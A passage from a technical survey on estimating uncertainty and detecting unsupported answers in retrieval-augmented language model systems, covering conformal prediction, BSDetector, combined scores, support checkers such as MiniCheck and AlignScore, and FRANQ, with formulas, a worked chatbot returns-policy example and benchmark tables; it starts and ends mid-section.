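The combined score's advantage there was calibration. The researchers also converted perplexity into a probability, using a logistic regression with that one feature, so the comparison was fair. Expected calibration error was 0.072 for perplexity and 0.035 for the combined score, and the Brier scores were 0.187 and 0.150. However, perplexity was slightly better for a system that flags only near-certain errors. With precision of at least 95%, it caught a median of 37% of the unsupported answers, compared with 30% for the combined score.

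On RAGTruth, the combined score ranked better than perplexity, at 0.643 against 0.584. Mean token probability alone reached 0.632, so most of this gain does not require drift or a combination of scores.

### Conformal prediction

Another approach measures uncertainty by how many answers the system must offer to be reasonably sure of including the right one. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee, but it needs a list of possible answers. *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) therefore turned eight datasets into multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini wrote the incorrect answer choices for several of them.

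The method starts with $n$ calibration questions whose right answers are known. For each one, the program takes the probability $p$ that the model gave the right option and computes $1 - p$, which is high when the model did badly. It sorts these numbers and picks a threshold $\hat{q}$, the number in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ counting from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user will accept. For a new question $x$, it keeps every option $c$ that meets the threshold:

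$$\mathcal{S}_\alpha(x) = \{\, c : 1 - p_c(x) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

With 19 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 18th smallest number. Suppose it is 0.8. The shop's model gives "14 days" a probability of 0.6, "30 days" 0.25, "7 days" 0.1 and "60 days" 0.05. Only the first two have $1 - p$ of 0.8 or less, so the set contains "14 days" and "30 days", and its size is 2.

If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the number for its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The chance that it takes one of the lowest 18 is 90%, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This is an average over questions, and the chance for a particular set may differ.

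A larger prediction set means more uncertainty, but of a different kind than entropy measures. Entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, so a model that is confidently wrong has low entropy. In conformal prediction, confident errors on the calibration questions raise the threshold and make later sets larger. If the threshold in the example were 0.92, the set would also include "7 days", even though the model's probabilities had not changed.

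### What retrieval did to the prediction sets

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight RAG methods, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B, at $\alpha = 0.1$. They averaged the set sizes from the rule above and from a related rule that adds up the probabilities of the more likely options. For three datasets they also added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones. The table gives accuracy and average set size for the simplest method, which retrieves once and then answers:

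| Task | No documents | 10 retrieved | 10 retrieved and 10 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a description of a code change | 21%, 4.64 | 76%, 2.46 | 22%, 4.47 |
| Checking claims made in conversation | 47%, 2.55 | 72%, 2.05 | 47%, 2.36 |
| Completing short programs | 88%, 1.66 | 86%, 1.69 | 85%, 1.64 |

Retrieval made the model more accurate and more certain on the first two tasks, and the irrelevant documents undid nearly all the gain in accuracy. Set sizes grew again, so this measure did respond to the noise, but they did not return to their original level. On conversational claims, accuracy with the irrelevant documents was the same as with no documents, yet the sets were smaller (2.36 against 2.55). This effect, seen here with a measure that takes errors into account, is milder than the one Soudani and colleagues found. The code-change task had only 82 test questions, so its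 figures are less precise.

Across RAG methods, higher average accuracy went with smaller prediction sets, with a correlation of −0.76. Some of this follows from how conformal prediction chooses its threshold. The clearest exception was REPLUG, which runs the model separately on each passage and averages the probabilities. On the code-change task it was right 73% of the time, almost as often as the simplest method, but its average set size was 4.63 instead of 2.46. A system's uncertainty can therefore depend heavily on how it merges the passages, even when accuracy is about the same.

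To detect errors, an uncertainty score has to differ between questions within one system. Nguyen and colleagues split the questions by whether the model could answer them without documents. On health claims, the simplest RAG method got 88% of the known questions right but only 27% of the others. The average set sizes were 2.59 and 2.69, out of three options, so set size barely distinguished the mostly correct group from the mostly wrong one. The difference in set size was larger on CRAG, a collection of general questions, where the averages were 2.08 and 2.55 and accuracy was 82% and 50%.

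Retrieving many more documents did not reliably help, and it could raise certainty without raising accuracy. The HyDE method has the model write an imaginary passage answering the question, then searches for similar documents. On the code-change task, going from 10 to 500 documents left HyDE's accuracy at 73% but reduced its set size from 2.38 to 2.16, which indicates greater certainty. On olympiad mathematics, its accuracy fell from 40% to 24%, about the same as guessing among four options, while its set size rose only from 3.69 to 3.83.

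Text in the prompt that is not evidence can change uncertainty too. Nguyen and colleagues showed the model the probabilities it had given each option on an earlier attempt. On the code-change task, the simplest method's accuracy fell slightly, from 76% to 73%, but its average set size rose from 2.46 to 3.79. A developer who feeds a model's confidence back to it should therefore choose a new threshold afterwards.

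Conformal prediction is hard to apply directly to the shop's chatbot, because customers do not supply a list of possible answers. Its guarantee also holds only while new questions resemble the calibration questions. *CAS* (2026), which applies the method to systems that search repeatedly, formally assumes that calibration and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method for selecting passages that support or refute a claim. The method came close to the promised coverage on the kind of data used for calibration, but fell short by up to 12.7 percentage points on claims from a different dataset. The shop would face the same risk whenever it added a product range, rewrote its policies or changed its search program, and would need newly labelled questions to reset the threshold.

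## How are uncertainty and self-evaluation combined into one score?

Comparing sampled answers cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Self-evaluation sometimes can, but its scores are often too high and take only a few distinct values. A detector that uses both may catch errors that one of them misses. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) cites several recommendations to combine them.

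### BSDetector

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) introduced BSDetector, a detector that needs only the text the model returns. The model first answers the question by greedy decoding, and the user receives this answer. BSDetector then asks the same question five more times, sampling tokens at random and adding an instruction to explain the answer step by step. It uses these five answers only for comparison.

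An NLI classifier compares each sampled answer $y_i$ with the first answer $y$, in both orders. The similarity $s_i$ is 1 minus the average probability of contradiction. NLI classifiers can be unreliable on single-word answers, so the program also sets $r_i$ to 1 if the two answers match exactly and to 0 if they don't. Observed consistency is a weighted average of the two measures over the $k$ samples:

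$$O = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl[\alpha\, s_i + (1-\alpha)\, r_i\bigr]$$

Next, the program shows the model the question and its first answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The model must write an explanation and then choose "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure". A second prompt asks whether the model is really sure and offers the same options. "Correct" counts as 1, "Incorrect" as 0 and "I am not sure" as 0.5, and the average of the two replies is the self-evaluation score $S$. Chen and Mueller chose options instead of a scale from 0 to 100 because models nearly always rated themselves above 90.

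The overall confidence is

$$C = \beta\, O + (1-\beta)\, S$$

and the risk score is $1 - C$. Chen and Mueller used $k = 5$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.7$ throughout their main experiments. They write that $\beta$ should be larger the more one trusts the model's self-evaluation, but in their formula $\beta$ multiplies consistency. A developer who trusts self-evaluation should therefore lower it.

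Each answer requires seven extra model calls, five for the samples and two for the verdicts, plus some cheap NLI checks.

### An error that self-evaluation catches, and one that it misses

Suppose the shop's chatbot correctly answers "14 days" to the customer with opened headphones. Three of the five samples give "14 days", one gives "two weeks" and one gives "30 days". The three exact matches score 1 each. "Two weeks" has an $s_i$ of 0.95 but isn't an exact match, so it scores 0.76. "30 days" has an $s_i$ of 0.05 and scores 0.04. $O$ is the average of the five scores, also 0.76. The model chooses "Correct" both times, so $S$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.83.

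Another customer asks about an opened camera. The chatbot answers "30 days" without accounting for the word "opened", and all five samples give the same answer. $O$ is therefore 1, and consistency alone ranks this wrong answer above the right one about headphones. When the model has to explain whether "30 days" is correct, its explanation takes into account that the camera was opened, and it chooses "Incorrect" twice. $S$ is therefore 0, and $C$ falls to 0.70, below the 0.83 of the right answer.

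Self-evaluation only narrowly corrects the ranking here. With $\beta = 0.7$, it can lower the score by at most 0.3, so a unanimous wrong answer always scores at least 0.70. If the model had chosen "I am not sure" twice, $C$ would have been 0.85, and the wrong answer would still have ranked above the right one.

Suppose the shop has cut the period for opened goods to 7 days, but the search returns the old page. The chatbot answers "14 days", and all five samples agree. The model checks the answer against the same page and chooses "Correct" twice. The wrong answer therefore gets the best possible score: $O$ and $S$ are both 1, so their weighted average $C$ is 1 for any $\beta$.

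### How much does combining contribute?

Chen and Mueller tested BSDetector on two OpenAI models, Text-Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The questions came from two sets of school mathematics problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense (CSQA), and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as bad if it was incorrect, and they did not give the models retrieved documents in any of the tests.

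On Text-Davinci-003, BSDetector's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. It scored 0.06 to 0.27 higher than the best of three simpler methods (token probability, plain sampling and self-evaluation). The table gives AUROC on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Plain sampling omits self-evaluation, exact matching and the instruction to explain each sampled answer. The method in the third column omits only that instruction.

| Questions | Plain sampling | Self-evaluation | BSDetector without step-by-step samples | Full BSDetector |
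|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

The full detector scores far higher than both simple methods, but much of its lead comes from sampling step-by-step answers rather than from combining two signals. On GSM8K, the combination without step-by-step samples scored almost the same as self-evaluation alone, and adding the instruction to reason raised AUROC by 0.11. GPT-3.5 Turbo's first answers to these problems were right only 47% of the time. Answers worked out step by step are probably right more often, so the detector is partly checking the first answer against better ones. Step-by-step reasoning has less room to improve answers when a question only requires reading a number off the returns policy. On TriviaQA, where most questions also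 need little reasoning, the instruction added only 0.025.

Self-evaluation was close to chance on CSQA, so it probably doesn't explain why the combination beat plain sampling. Exact matching is a better explanation, because NLI classifiers do poorly on short answer choices like those in CSQA. When Chen and Mueller removed exact matching from the full detector, its AUROC on CSQA fell from 0.769 to 0.727.

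The best evidence for combining the two scores comes from TriviaQA. The detector without step-by-step samples scored 0.10 higher there than the better of the two simple methods. Exact matching accounts for perhaps 0.02 of that gain, judging by how much the full detector's score fell without it. Chen and Mueller did not test the improved consistency score without self-evaluation, which would have shown how much self-evaluation contributes.

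Other tests suggest that the settings need adjusting for each task. Measuring similarity by the share of words two answers have in common raised AUROC to 0.857 on CSQA but lowered it to 0.650 on TriviaQA. Sampling ten answers instead of five raised it by 0.03 on CSQA and 0.01 on the mathematics sets, and made almost no difference on TriviaQA.

BSDetector can also choose among several answers to the same question. When Chen and Mueller sampled five answers to each question and returned the one with the highest confidence, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47% to 69% on GSM8K, but only from 73.5% to 76% on TriviaQA. This took about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

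### Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model

Chen and Mueller developed BSDetector at Cleanlab, which now sells a detector of similar design called the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). TLM is a program that calls a language model, not a language model itself. According to *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, which Mueller co-wrote, TLM combines self-reflection, consistency across sampled responses and "probabilistic measures". The first two are BSDetector's $S$ and $O$. The third presumably means token probabilities, which BSDetector does not use.

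TLM takes a RAG system's answer and the prompt that produced it, including the retrieved passages, and returns a score between 0 and 1. It requires no training or labelled answers, and a developer can choose which language model it calls. In Cleanlab's own benchmark, TLM called GPT-4o-mini.

Cleanlab's description omits the formula, the weights, the number of samples, the self-evaluation questions and how token probabilities enter the score. Readers therefore can't calculate a TLM score by hand, as in the examples above, or tell which of the three signals is responsible when TLM does well. A shop can still measure TLM's accuracy on labelled answers, but should repeat the measurement whenever Cleanlab changes the product.

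### When does averaging two scores help?

Two detectors are worth combining if they make different mistakes. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each detector's risk scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and the same among wrong ones, but the average is higher by $\delta$ among wrong answers. Draw one wrong and one right answer at random. The difference between their scores is normal with mean $\delta$ and variance 2, so the probability that the wrong answer scores higher is

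$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a $\delta$ of 0.95.

Now average two such detectors with the same $\delta$. The gap between the means is still $\delta$, but some of the random variation cancels out. If the correlation between the two scores is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

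$$\frac{1 + 1 + 2\rho}{4} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Dividing the gap by the new standard deviation gives the separation of the averaged score:

$$\delta_{\text{avg}} = \delta \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

Averaging therefore multiplies the separation by 1.41 if the detectors are independent and by 1 if they are identical. For two detectors that each have an AUROC of 0.75, the result is:

| Correlation $\rho$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
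|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the average | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second detector adds only about 0.01 to the AUROC, and more detectors of the same kind hardly help. The variance of the average of $K$ detector scores is $(1 + (K-1)\rho)/K$, which never falls below $\rho$, so at this correlation even an unlimited number of detectors would reach an AUROC of only 0.77.

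Averaging can also make detection worse if one detector is much weaker. For example, two independent detectors with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.60 have separations of 1.19 and 0.36. A plain average of their scores has an AUROC of 0.78, which is worse than the stronger detector alone, while the best possible weights give 0.81.

A simple rule determines whether the weaker detector deserves any weight. Give the stronger detector a weight of 1 and the weaker one a small weight $w$. The gap between the means grows from $\delta_1$ to $\delta_1 + w\delta_2$, while the standard deviation grows by a factor of about $1 + \rho w$. The separation therefore improves only if

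$$\delta_2 > \rho\, \delta_1$$

In the example, $\delta_2/\delta_1$ is 0.30. The weaker detector deserves some weight if the correlation is below 0.30 and none if it is higher.

Whether self-evaluation passes this test depends on its correlation with sampling consistency, which Chen and Mueller do not report. The correlation cannot be inferred from their TriviaQA results either. In the normal model, two independent detectors with AUROCs of 0.689 and 0.655 would reach at most 0.74 when combined, but the version of BSDetector without step-by-step samples reached 0.79. Exact matching may explain some of the difference. The model also fits $S$ poorly, because $S$ is an average of two replies and can take only five values.

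A developer can measure the correlation between the two detectors' scores on a few hundred labelled answers, but should measure it separately for right and wrong answers. Both detectors tend to score wrong answers higher, so their scores will be correlated in a mixed sample even if their mistakes are unrelated. If half the answers are wrong, two detectors with AUROCs of 0.75 and unrelated mistakes would show a correlation of about 0.19.

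There is reason to expect the two signals to correlate substantially in RAG, because the same model writes the samples and the verdicts from the same parametric knowledge and passages. A misleading passage can therefore affect both. Soudani and colleagues found that uncertainty scores usually fell even when a passage led the model to a wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues found that stated confidence hardly changed when two of three passages supported a wrong answer.

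Such shared failures limit how well any combination of the two signals can work. Suppose 30% of the shop's wrong answers come from outdated pages, and both signals look the same for these as for right answers. The detector can do no better than chance on those errors. Even if it ranked every other wrong answer above all the right ones, its AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.85.

### Multiplying instead of adding

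Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) multiply token probabilities by consistency in *CoCoA*. They avoid self-evaluation, and they criticise BSDetector because it relies on the model's ability to judge its own confidence in text and requires someone to choose a weight.

They start from minimum Bayes risk, a rule that machine translation programs use to choose an output. The rule treats the model's other possible answers $y'$ as candidates for the truth and calculates the average loss from giving answer $y$ instead:

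$$R(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\; r(y, y')$$

Two familiar uncertainty scores are the same risk calculation with different losses $r$. If the loss is 1 whenever the two answers differ in any way, the average loss is $1 - p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the sequence probability. If the loss is $1 - s(y, y')$, where $s$ is the answers' similarity in meaning, the average loss is the inconsistency between the answer and the samples.

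Vashurin and colleagues choose a loss that includes both. They multiply the dissimilarity by $u(y \mid x)$, an uncertainty score from the answer's own token probabilities. Since $u$ does not depend on $y'$, it can be moved outside the average, and with $M$ samples the combined score is

$$U(y \mid x) = u(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - s(y, y^{(i)})\bigr)$$

Suppose the shop's model gives "14 days" a probability of 0.69 and "30 days" a probability of 0.25, and seven of ten samples mean 14 days and three mean 30. If $u$ is the negative log-probability and inconsistency is the share of samples that disagree with a reply, "14 days" scores 0.37 × 0.3 = 0.11 and "30 days" scores 1.39 × 0.7 = 0.97. The two products differ by a factor of about 9, while inconsistency alone differs by a factor of 2.3.

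Starting from a loss of $u + (1 - s)$, the same steps would lead to the sum instead of the product. The derivation therefore does not show that multiplying is better than adding, and the choice between them has to be based on experiments.

A product also has a drawback that a sum avoids, because if either factor is close to zero, the other hardly matters. When all the samples repeat "30 days", the inconsistency is close to 0 and so is the combined score, even if the token probabilities indicate doubt. Multiplying the risk scores from BSDetector's two parts, $(1 - O)$ and $(1 - S)$, would have the same effect. In the camera example, that product is 0, so self-evaluation could not have corrected the order.

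Vashurin and colleagues tested the base (not instruction-tuned) versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for withholding up to half of the answers, averaged over TriviaQA, CoQA, GSM8K and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects).

| Model | Sequence probability | Inconsistency | Their product | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
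| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.451 | 0.356 | −0.064 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.509 | 0.423 | −0.029 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.475 | 0.494 | 0.511 | 0.439 | 0.118 |

The product beat both of its parts on all three models, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 over the better one. The gains were larger in translation, where Llama's PRR rose from 0.421 with inconsistency alone to 0.519 with the product. P(True) did little better than withholding answers at random on Falcon, and slightly worse than random on the other two models. For base models this small, a developer would have little reason to add self-evaluation to the score.

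The product had no clear advantage over inconsistency alone on CoQA, the only one of the four question sets that supplies a passage, as RAG does. On Llama it scored 0.349 against 0.375 for inconsistency alone, on Mistral 0.383 against 0.379, and on Falcon 0.396 against 0.408. Most of the product's average gain on Llama came from MMLU, a multiple-choice set where it scored 0.485 against 0.392.

Vashurin and colleagues report that adding works less well than multiplying. Their results with sequence probability support this, but with perplexity the sum did at least as well as the product on question answering, averaging 0.456 to the product's 0.454 on Llama, 0.500 to 0.494 on Mistral and 0.526 to 0.523 on Falcon. This is probably because the negative log-probability of a long answer can be far above 1 and outweigh an inconsistency score that never exceeds 1, while averaging over tokens keeps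 the two closer in size. With mean token entropy, the sum did much worse than the product for greedy answers but about as well for sampled ones. These tests used sums without weights or rescaling, so they don't show that BSDetector's weighted average is inferior.

To avoid the extra computation of sampling, Vashurin and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the inconsistency score from the model's internal state after a single answer. The network is trained on scores computed from earlier samples, so nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. With predicted scores in place of sampled ones, average PRR on question answering was 0.449 for Llama, 0.503 for Mistral and 0.492 for Falcon, a drop of less than 0.02 in each case. The method requires access to the model's internal state, which commercial providers do not normally offer.

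### Weights learned from labelled answers

BSDetector has one fixed weight for every task. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), who work for the healthcare company CVS Health, propose in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* that developers fit the weights to their own data. Their combined detector is a weighted average of $K$ confidence scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, C_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

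There are three kinds of scores. Consistency scores compare the answer with other sampled answers, using exact match, NLI, semantic entropy or text similarity. Token scores include the average and the lowest token probability. Judge scores come from the answering model or another model, which chooses from the same three options as in BSDetector. To put semantic entropy on the same 0-to-1 range as the other scores, Bouchard and Chauhan divide it by its highest possible value and subtract the result from 1. With ten answers, the highest possible value is 2.30, so a semantic entropy of 0.61 gives a confidence of 1 − 0.61/2.30, or 0.73.

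To fit the weights, the developer needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong. A search program tries many sets of weights, keeps the set with the highest AUROC, and then chooses a threshold, such as the one with the best F1. It can also choose the weights and the threshold together. A judge that approves nearly every answer can get a weight of zero, which BSDetector's fixed weights do not allow. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the free Python package that contains the code.

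Bouchard and Chauhan asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro 1,000 questions from each of six question sets, with 15 samples per question and no retrieved documents. They fitted and tested the weights on each set using five-fold cross-validation. The table gives F1 scores for Gemini's answers. F1 here measures how well a detector identifies right answers, not wrong ones.

| Questions | Best consistency score | Best token score | Best judge | Tuned combination |
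|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The tuned combination clearly beat the best single score only on GSM8K. However, this comparison favors the single scores, because the best one was chosen for each dataset after the results were known. The lowest token probability did very well on NQ-Open but was among the weaker scores on GSM8K, which a developer would not know in advance. The combination ranked first or second on every dataset, so its main benefit was that it avoided the risk of choosing a poor score.

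The correlation argument helps explain why the gains were small. The consistency scores all come from the same 15 samples, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. The judges could have added different information, but they were weak. On SVAMP, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, against 0.88 for the best consistency score. Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer models or other prompts might produce better judges.

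More elaborate fitting may not improve the combined score. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression, which Ansari and Agrahari used to combine perplexity with semantic drift, but most of the individual scores performed better than the resulting combined score.

The main drawback of this approach is that it needs labelled answers. The test answers came from the same question sets as the answers used for fitting, so the results do not show how well the weights would work on other question sets. As with a conformal threshold, the shop might need to label new answers after changing its chatbot's model or its search program.

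### Asking a second model only when the first is unsure

The designs above compute every score for every answer. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) run the more compute-intensive check, a comparison with a second model's answers, only in doubtful cases. They found that detectors based on one model's samples perform nearly as well as a supervised detector with the same limited access, so refining the consistency score would gain little. The second model's answers provide new information, which raises the best performance a detector can achieve.

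Xue and colleagues use a two-stage method. The program first computes the ordinary consistency score and, if it is clearly low or clearly high, returns a verdict immediately. If the score falls in between, where the verdict is uncertain, the program calls a second model and checks whether the two models' answers agree. Xue and colleagues report that this maintains high accuracy with much less computation than calling the second model every time.

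Suppose the shop sends answers with an inconsistency below 0.2 and withholds those above 0.6. The "14 days" reply has an inconsistency of 0.3, which is between the two limits, so it goes to the second model. If that model also answers "14 days", the customer receives the reply. If a quarter of all answers fall between the limits, the shop pays for the second model only on that quarter.

However, the saving comes partly from skipping answers where a second model could help most. When the chatbot wrongly repeats "30 days" for the opened camera in every sample, the inconsistency is 0, so the program sends the answer to the customer without calling the second model. Extending the interval down to 0 would catch some of these errors, but the program would then call the second model for every unanimous answer, including the correct ones.

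*Uncovering Confident Failures* describes a method for detecting these errors. It uses several models of similar size and compares the average similarity among one model's own answers with the average similarity between answers from different models. A large gap means that the model's answers are consistent with one another but differ from the other models' answers. If the chatbot's samples have a similarity of 1 with one another but only 0.2 with the other models' answers, the gap is 0.8, which suggests that the repeated "30 days" may be wrong. The shop would have to pay for several models on every question, and the gap would still be close to zero if all of them misread the policy in the same way or received the same outdated page.

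## How can a score take account of whether the documents support the answer?

Sampling and self-evaluation both depend on the model that wrote the answer, so they can share its mistakes. A support checker is a separate model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement. A detector can use the checker's result as a risk score by itself, or use it to decide how much weight to give different uncertainty scores.

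### How a support checker works

A support checker $M$ takes a document $D$ and a claim $c$ and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a common rule for several documents, which is that a claim counts as supported if at least one of them supports it. The claim's score is then the highest it gets from any document:

$$\text{support}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

If this exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5, the checker passes the claim.

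An ordinary NLI classifier can check whether the documents support a claim, with "entailment" meaning supported and both "contradiction" and "neutral" meaning unsupported. But these classifiers are trained on examples that are simpler than the claims in RAG answers. To check "You have 14 days to return opened headphones if you keep the receipt", a classifier must confirm both the 14-day period and the receipt requirement, which the policy may mention in different paragraphs.

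AlignScore is a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on data from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering and summarisation. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains that AlignScore splits the context into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, then averages the best score for each sentence. If nine sentences score 0.95 and a tenth, containing an invented deadline, scores 0.05, the average is still 0.86, so a developer who wants to catch single errors should also check the lowest sentence score.

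MiniCheck, whose scores contributed most to Soudani and colleagues' correction, is accurate because it was trained on harder examples. Its developers took claims written by people and had GPT-3.5 split them into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. For the shop, these might be "Opened audio products are category B goods" and "Customers have 14 days to return category B goods". GPT-4 then wrote one document that included all the sentences and others that each left one out. The documents use nearly the same words, but only the complete one supports the whole claim, so a model cannot learn to tell them apart by matching words. The developers made further examples by deleting sentences from real documents, which brought the total to about 14,000, and added 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset.

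They compared checkers on ten collections of human-labeled claims. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores about 50%.

| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost of about 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 trained only on NLI data | 770 million | 61.4% | $0.24 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
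| MiniCheck, largest version | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | Unpublished | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| GPT-4 | Unpublished | 75.3% | $107 |

The largest MiniCheck is also a Flan-T5 model, so its 13-point lead over the first row comes from the training data. Today's language models are much better than GPT-4 and would probably beat MiniCheck, though at a higher cost.

Accuracy varied widely between collections. MiniCheck reached 85.2% on one set of long answers written from retrieved documents, but only 59.0% on answers to questions from subject experts, where no checker exceeded 60%. Splitting sentences into single facts before checking them, as RAGAS does, did not reliably help. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and increased the cost to two to four times as much.

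Other checkers differ mainly in what they return. Vectara's HHEM gives one score for a pair of texts, while Lynx gives a pass or a fail. LettuceDetect labels each token of the answer, so it can highlight unsupported phrases.

### Why support is not enough

Even a perfect support checker would pass the answer "14 days", which comes from the shop's outdated page, and the sentence about unopened goods, which is true but unhelpful. Improving the checker cannot fix either case, because the documents do support both answers.

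A checker that perfectly identified unsupported claims would also flag many true ones. Fadeeva and colleagues labelled claims from long answers for both support and truth. Of the claims written by a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 63% had no support in the retrieved passages but only 6% were false. If a detector flagged every unsupported claim, at most 9% of the flagged claims would be false. The prompt had told the model to draw half its claims from its own knowledge, so the mismatch between support and truth would be smaller in an ordinary RAG system.

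AlignScore was designed to detect unsupported claims, and it did so here with an AUROC of 0.86. It was barely better than chance at detecting false claims, with a PR-AUC of 0.075 compared with a chance level of 0.06.

### FRANQ: two routes to a true claim

Fadeeva and colleagues designed FRANQ to find false claims, whether or not the passages support them. A claim $c$ is either faithful to the passages $r$ or not, so the probability that it is true has two parts:

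$$P(c \text{ true}) = P(\text{faithful})\, P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + \bigl(1 - P(\text{faithful})\bigr)\, P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful})$$

AlignScore gives the probability that the claim is faithful. The other two probabilities each come from a different uncertainty score.

Suppose the faithful branch gives a claim a 0.7 probability of being true and the unfaithful branch gives it 0.2. If AlignScore is 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.65. If AlignScore is 0.1, the result is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.25.

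Lack of support does not always lower the result. For example, the chatbot's remark that refunds go to the customer's card is true, but the policy page does not mention it. If AlignScore is 0.1 and the unfaithful branch gives 0.9 because the model learned the fact well during training, the claim scores 0.88. Full support does not make a claim certain either, because the result cannot exceed the higher of the two branch scores.

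### A different score for each branch

For long answers, the faithful branch uses the probability that the model gave to the claim's tokens when it had the passages. The unfaithful branch uses the probability of the same tokens with the passages removed from the prompt:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{t \in S(c)} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $S(c)$ is the set of positions of the claim's tokens in the answer. The model processes the existing answer again without the passages, rather than writing a new one. The reasoning is that an unsupported claim came from parametric knowledge, so its score should not depend on the passages. This worked reasonably well on the unsupported claims of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The probability without passages had an AUROC of 0.667 for detecting false claims, compared with 0.538 with passages.

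For short answers, the faithful branch uses semantic entropy and the unfaithful branch uses the eigenvalue score. Fadeeva and colleagues chose these because they performed best in tests, but the evidence for treating the branches differently is weaker here. When AlignScore was above 0.5, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.781 and the eigenvalue score had 0.767. When AlignScore was below 0.5, the eigenvalue score did better, with 0.807 compared to 0.782 for semantic entropy. These differences are small and may not carry over to another model.

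### Turning the scores into probabilities

Most of these scores are not probabilities of being true. The eigenvalue score, for example, starts at 1 and rises with uncertainty. FRANQ therefore converts each score by isotonic regression, using claims already labelled true or false. After reversing any score where higher means more uncertain, the program looks for the function $f$ that never decreases and has the smallest squared error:

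$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(f(u_i) - t_i\bigr)^2$$

where $u_i$ is the raw score of claim $i$, and $t_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose five labelled claims, in order of rising score, are false, true, false, true and true. The second and third break the pattern, so the function gives both of them their average. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

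The main version of FRANQ fits the faithful branch on supported claims and the unfaithful branch on unsupported ones, because the same raw score can correspond to different risks in the two groups.

Isotonic regression keeps the order of scores within each branch, but it can change the order of the final results because it puts the two branches on the same scale. This common scale accounted for nearly all the gain on short answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama. PRR was 0.403 without calibration, 0.537 when both branches were fitted on all the labelled answers, and 0.541 when each was fitted on its own group.

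### How much FRANQ gains

The short-answer tests used Natural Questions (questions typed into Google), TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Each model received five Wikipedia passages per question. From each dataset, FRANQ had 200 questions for calibration and 1,000 for testing. GPT-4o marked the answers against reference answers, and refusals did not count. The table gives average PRR:

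| Model | AlignScore alone | Semantic entropy | Best single uncertainty score | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B Instruct | 0.207 | 0.525 | 0.525 (semantic entropy) | 0.541 |
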